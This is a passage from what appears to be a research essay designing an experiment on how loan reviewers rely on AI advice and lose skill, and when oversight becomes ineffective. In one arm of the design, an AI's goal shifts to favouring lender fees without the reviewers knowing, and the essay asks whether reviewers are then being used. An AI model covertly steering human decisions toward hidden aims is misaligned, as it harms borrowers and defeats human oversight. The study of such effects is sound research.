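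One study could combine all three experiments. It would need 700 reviewers from several lenders, recruited the same way regardless of their opinion of AI and randomly assigned to groups. They would judge old files only for loans that the lender granted, because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If half the borrowers defaulted, guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Everyone works unaided for the first four weeks, which measures their initial skill. For the next 42 weeks the groups differ.

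| Group | Reviewers | Weeks 5 to 46 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | They continue unaided |
| Steady AI | 200 | The AI is right 80% of the time |
| Changing quality | 200 | The AI's accuracy climbs from 60% to 90% in steps of ten points, then comes back down |
| Changing goal | 200 | The AI is the same as the steady one until the end of week 25, then favours fees |

In the last six weeks, everyone works without AI again.

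Half of the changing-quality group spends six weeks at each level and goes up and down once. The other half spends three weeks at each level and goes up and down twice. Comparing the two halves shows whether a slower pace shrinks the gap. In the changing-goal group, the experimenters tell half of the reviewers about the new goal in week 26 and the rest after the study ends. All participants agree beforehand to a study in which some recommendations may be misleading.

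While they have the AI, reviewers each judge 100 files a week. Ten of these come without a recommendation, to measure skill, and five come with the recommendation secretly reversed, to measure the AI's influence. Over six weeks, each reviewer judges 60 files unaided. For a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, chance alone would typically change unaided accuracy by about seven points from one six-week period to the next. A sudden fall of 30 points in one person's accuracy would therefore stand out, even if the group average declined smoothly, but a fall of ten would not.

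The taxometric test comes at the end of week 25. Until then, the steady and changing-goal groups receive the same treatment, so together they provide 400 comparable people. Adding the changing-quality group would repeat the error of merging different samples. Besides whether people adopt reversed advice and miss planted errors, the test could use the time they spend on each file and the number of documents they open.

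The gradient account would gain support if the CCFI were below 0.45, reliance at each level of quality were about the same whether quality was rising or falling, and the loss after withdrawal rose steadily with earlier reliance. The threshold account would gain support if individuals' skill or reliance dropped or jumped between neighbouring levels of quality and the change didn't reverse at the same level, even at the slower pace. A smooth result would count only against jumps that happen within a year, and in the skill-and-reliance model a collapse could take nine years.

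The categorical account depends mainly on the changing-goal group. Suppose ten of a week's 90 recommendations are made only to earn fees for the lender. Two reviewers who each follow 80 recommendations rely on them equally. But if one rejects the ten fee-driven recommendations and the other rejects ten sound ones, the first is still carrying out her instructions, while the second is earning fees for the lender. If nearly all the reviewers who knew about the goal behaved like the first, and nearly all the others behaved like the second, knowledge of the goal would be a good candidate for the condition that separates the two relations.

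A gradient theorist could correctly reply that reliance did differ on those ten files. But almost any condition that affects outcomes will also affect some measure of reliance if researchers define that measure narrowly enough. The pattern across people would be more useful evidence. If informed reviewers rejected anywhere from none to all ten of the fee-driven recommendations, and every number in between was common, knowing the goal would look like one more influence that works by degrees.

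| Criterion | Observable | Result favouring degree | Result favouring kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate types | CCFI in a single sample with identical treatment | Below 0.45 | Above 0.55 |
| Dependence | Accuracy and speed after withdrawal | The loss grows steadily with earlier reliance | The loss is small up to some level of reliance and large beyond it |
| Reversibility | Reliance and unaided skill at the same AI quality, going up and coming down | The same both ways once people have had time to adjust | Different both ways, however slow the pace |
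| Whose purposes the outcome serves | Fee-driven loans approved after the goal changes | Approvals vary continuously with reliance | Approvals split according to one condition, at equal overall reliance |

Of the results in the last column, an abrupt loss or a failure to return would support a threshold, while a split at equal reliance would support a categorical account. Separate types could support either because, as Ruscio and Wang point out, a threshold in the causes can also sort people into types.

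### Feeling in control

Reviewers can misjudge how much control they have, so asking them may give the wrong answer, though it would be much easier than a year of reversed recommendations. A reviewer may say that her own judgement decides 90% of her cases and still change her verdict almost every time the recommendation changes. Another may feel powerless because he has to click through three warnings to override the AI, even though he overrides it whenever he needs to.

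The study should therefore record a weekly rating of felt control and keep it separate from the measures of actual influence. The two could change at different times. Reviewers who learn only after the study that the AI was pursuing fees may suddenly feel that it had been using them. Their loss of control would have begun in week 26, but the news would cause the jump in their ratings. Researchers who survey people after a scandal could mistake such a jump for a threshold in the relation itself.

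Skill causes a different problem outside the experiment, because it affects which tools people choose. Careful reviewers may prefer an AI that shows its reasons, and hurried ones an AI with a single "accept" button. If the first group makes better decisions, their carefulness may explain all of the difference. Random assignment solves this within the study, but it also gives some people a tool they would never have chosen. Letting everyone choose between the two kinds of AI afterwards would show whether the reviewers who lost the most skill are more likely to choose the riskier tool.

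Two practical problems could also distort the results. Reviewers in the same office talk, and one who knows about the fees may tell a colleague who isn't meant to know. Putting everyone in an office in the same group would help, but the study would then need more people. Reviewers who dislike the AI may also quit, leaving behind those who defer to it. The experimenters should report which reviewers left each group and how skilled those reviewers were in the first four weeks.

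The unaided files may also affect the result, since ten a week give people some practice. If that practice preserves their skill, the study will miss a collapse that would happen in an office where the AI advised on every loan.

### What no experiment can settle

An experiment can show that approvals followed the AI's goal, but it can't settle whether having an end requires reflection. Someone who thinks it does could accept every result in the table and still say that the lender was using the reviewers, with the AI as its tool.

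Whether anyone was wronged is a moral question. Sharma and colleagues note that adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them, and that this is more likely to do harm without informed consent. The study could show what reviewers knew and whether they stood by their decisions once they knew more, but not how much a lender must tell its staff or whether someone who needs the salary is really free to refuse.

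Setting legal standards also requires a choice. Suppose the study found that reviewers catch 60% of bad recommendations when they have ten minutes per file and 30% when they have two. This would help a regulator decide what "effective" oversight means under the AI Act, but the regulator would still have to weigh the extra mistakes against the cost of more reviewers. If a reviewer with two minutes approves a loan that ruins the borrower, a court has to decide whether the reviewer, the lender or the AI's provider should pay.
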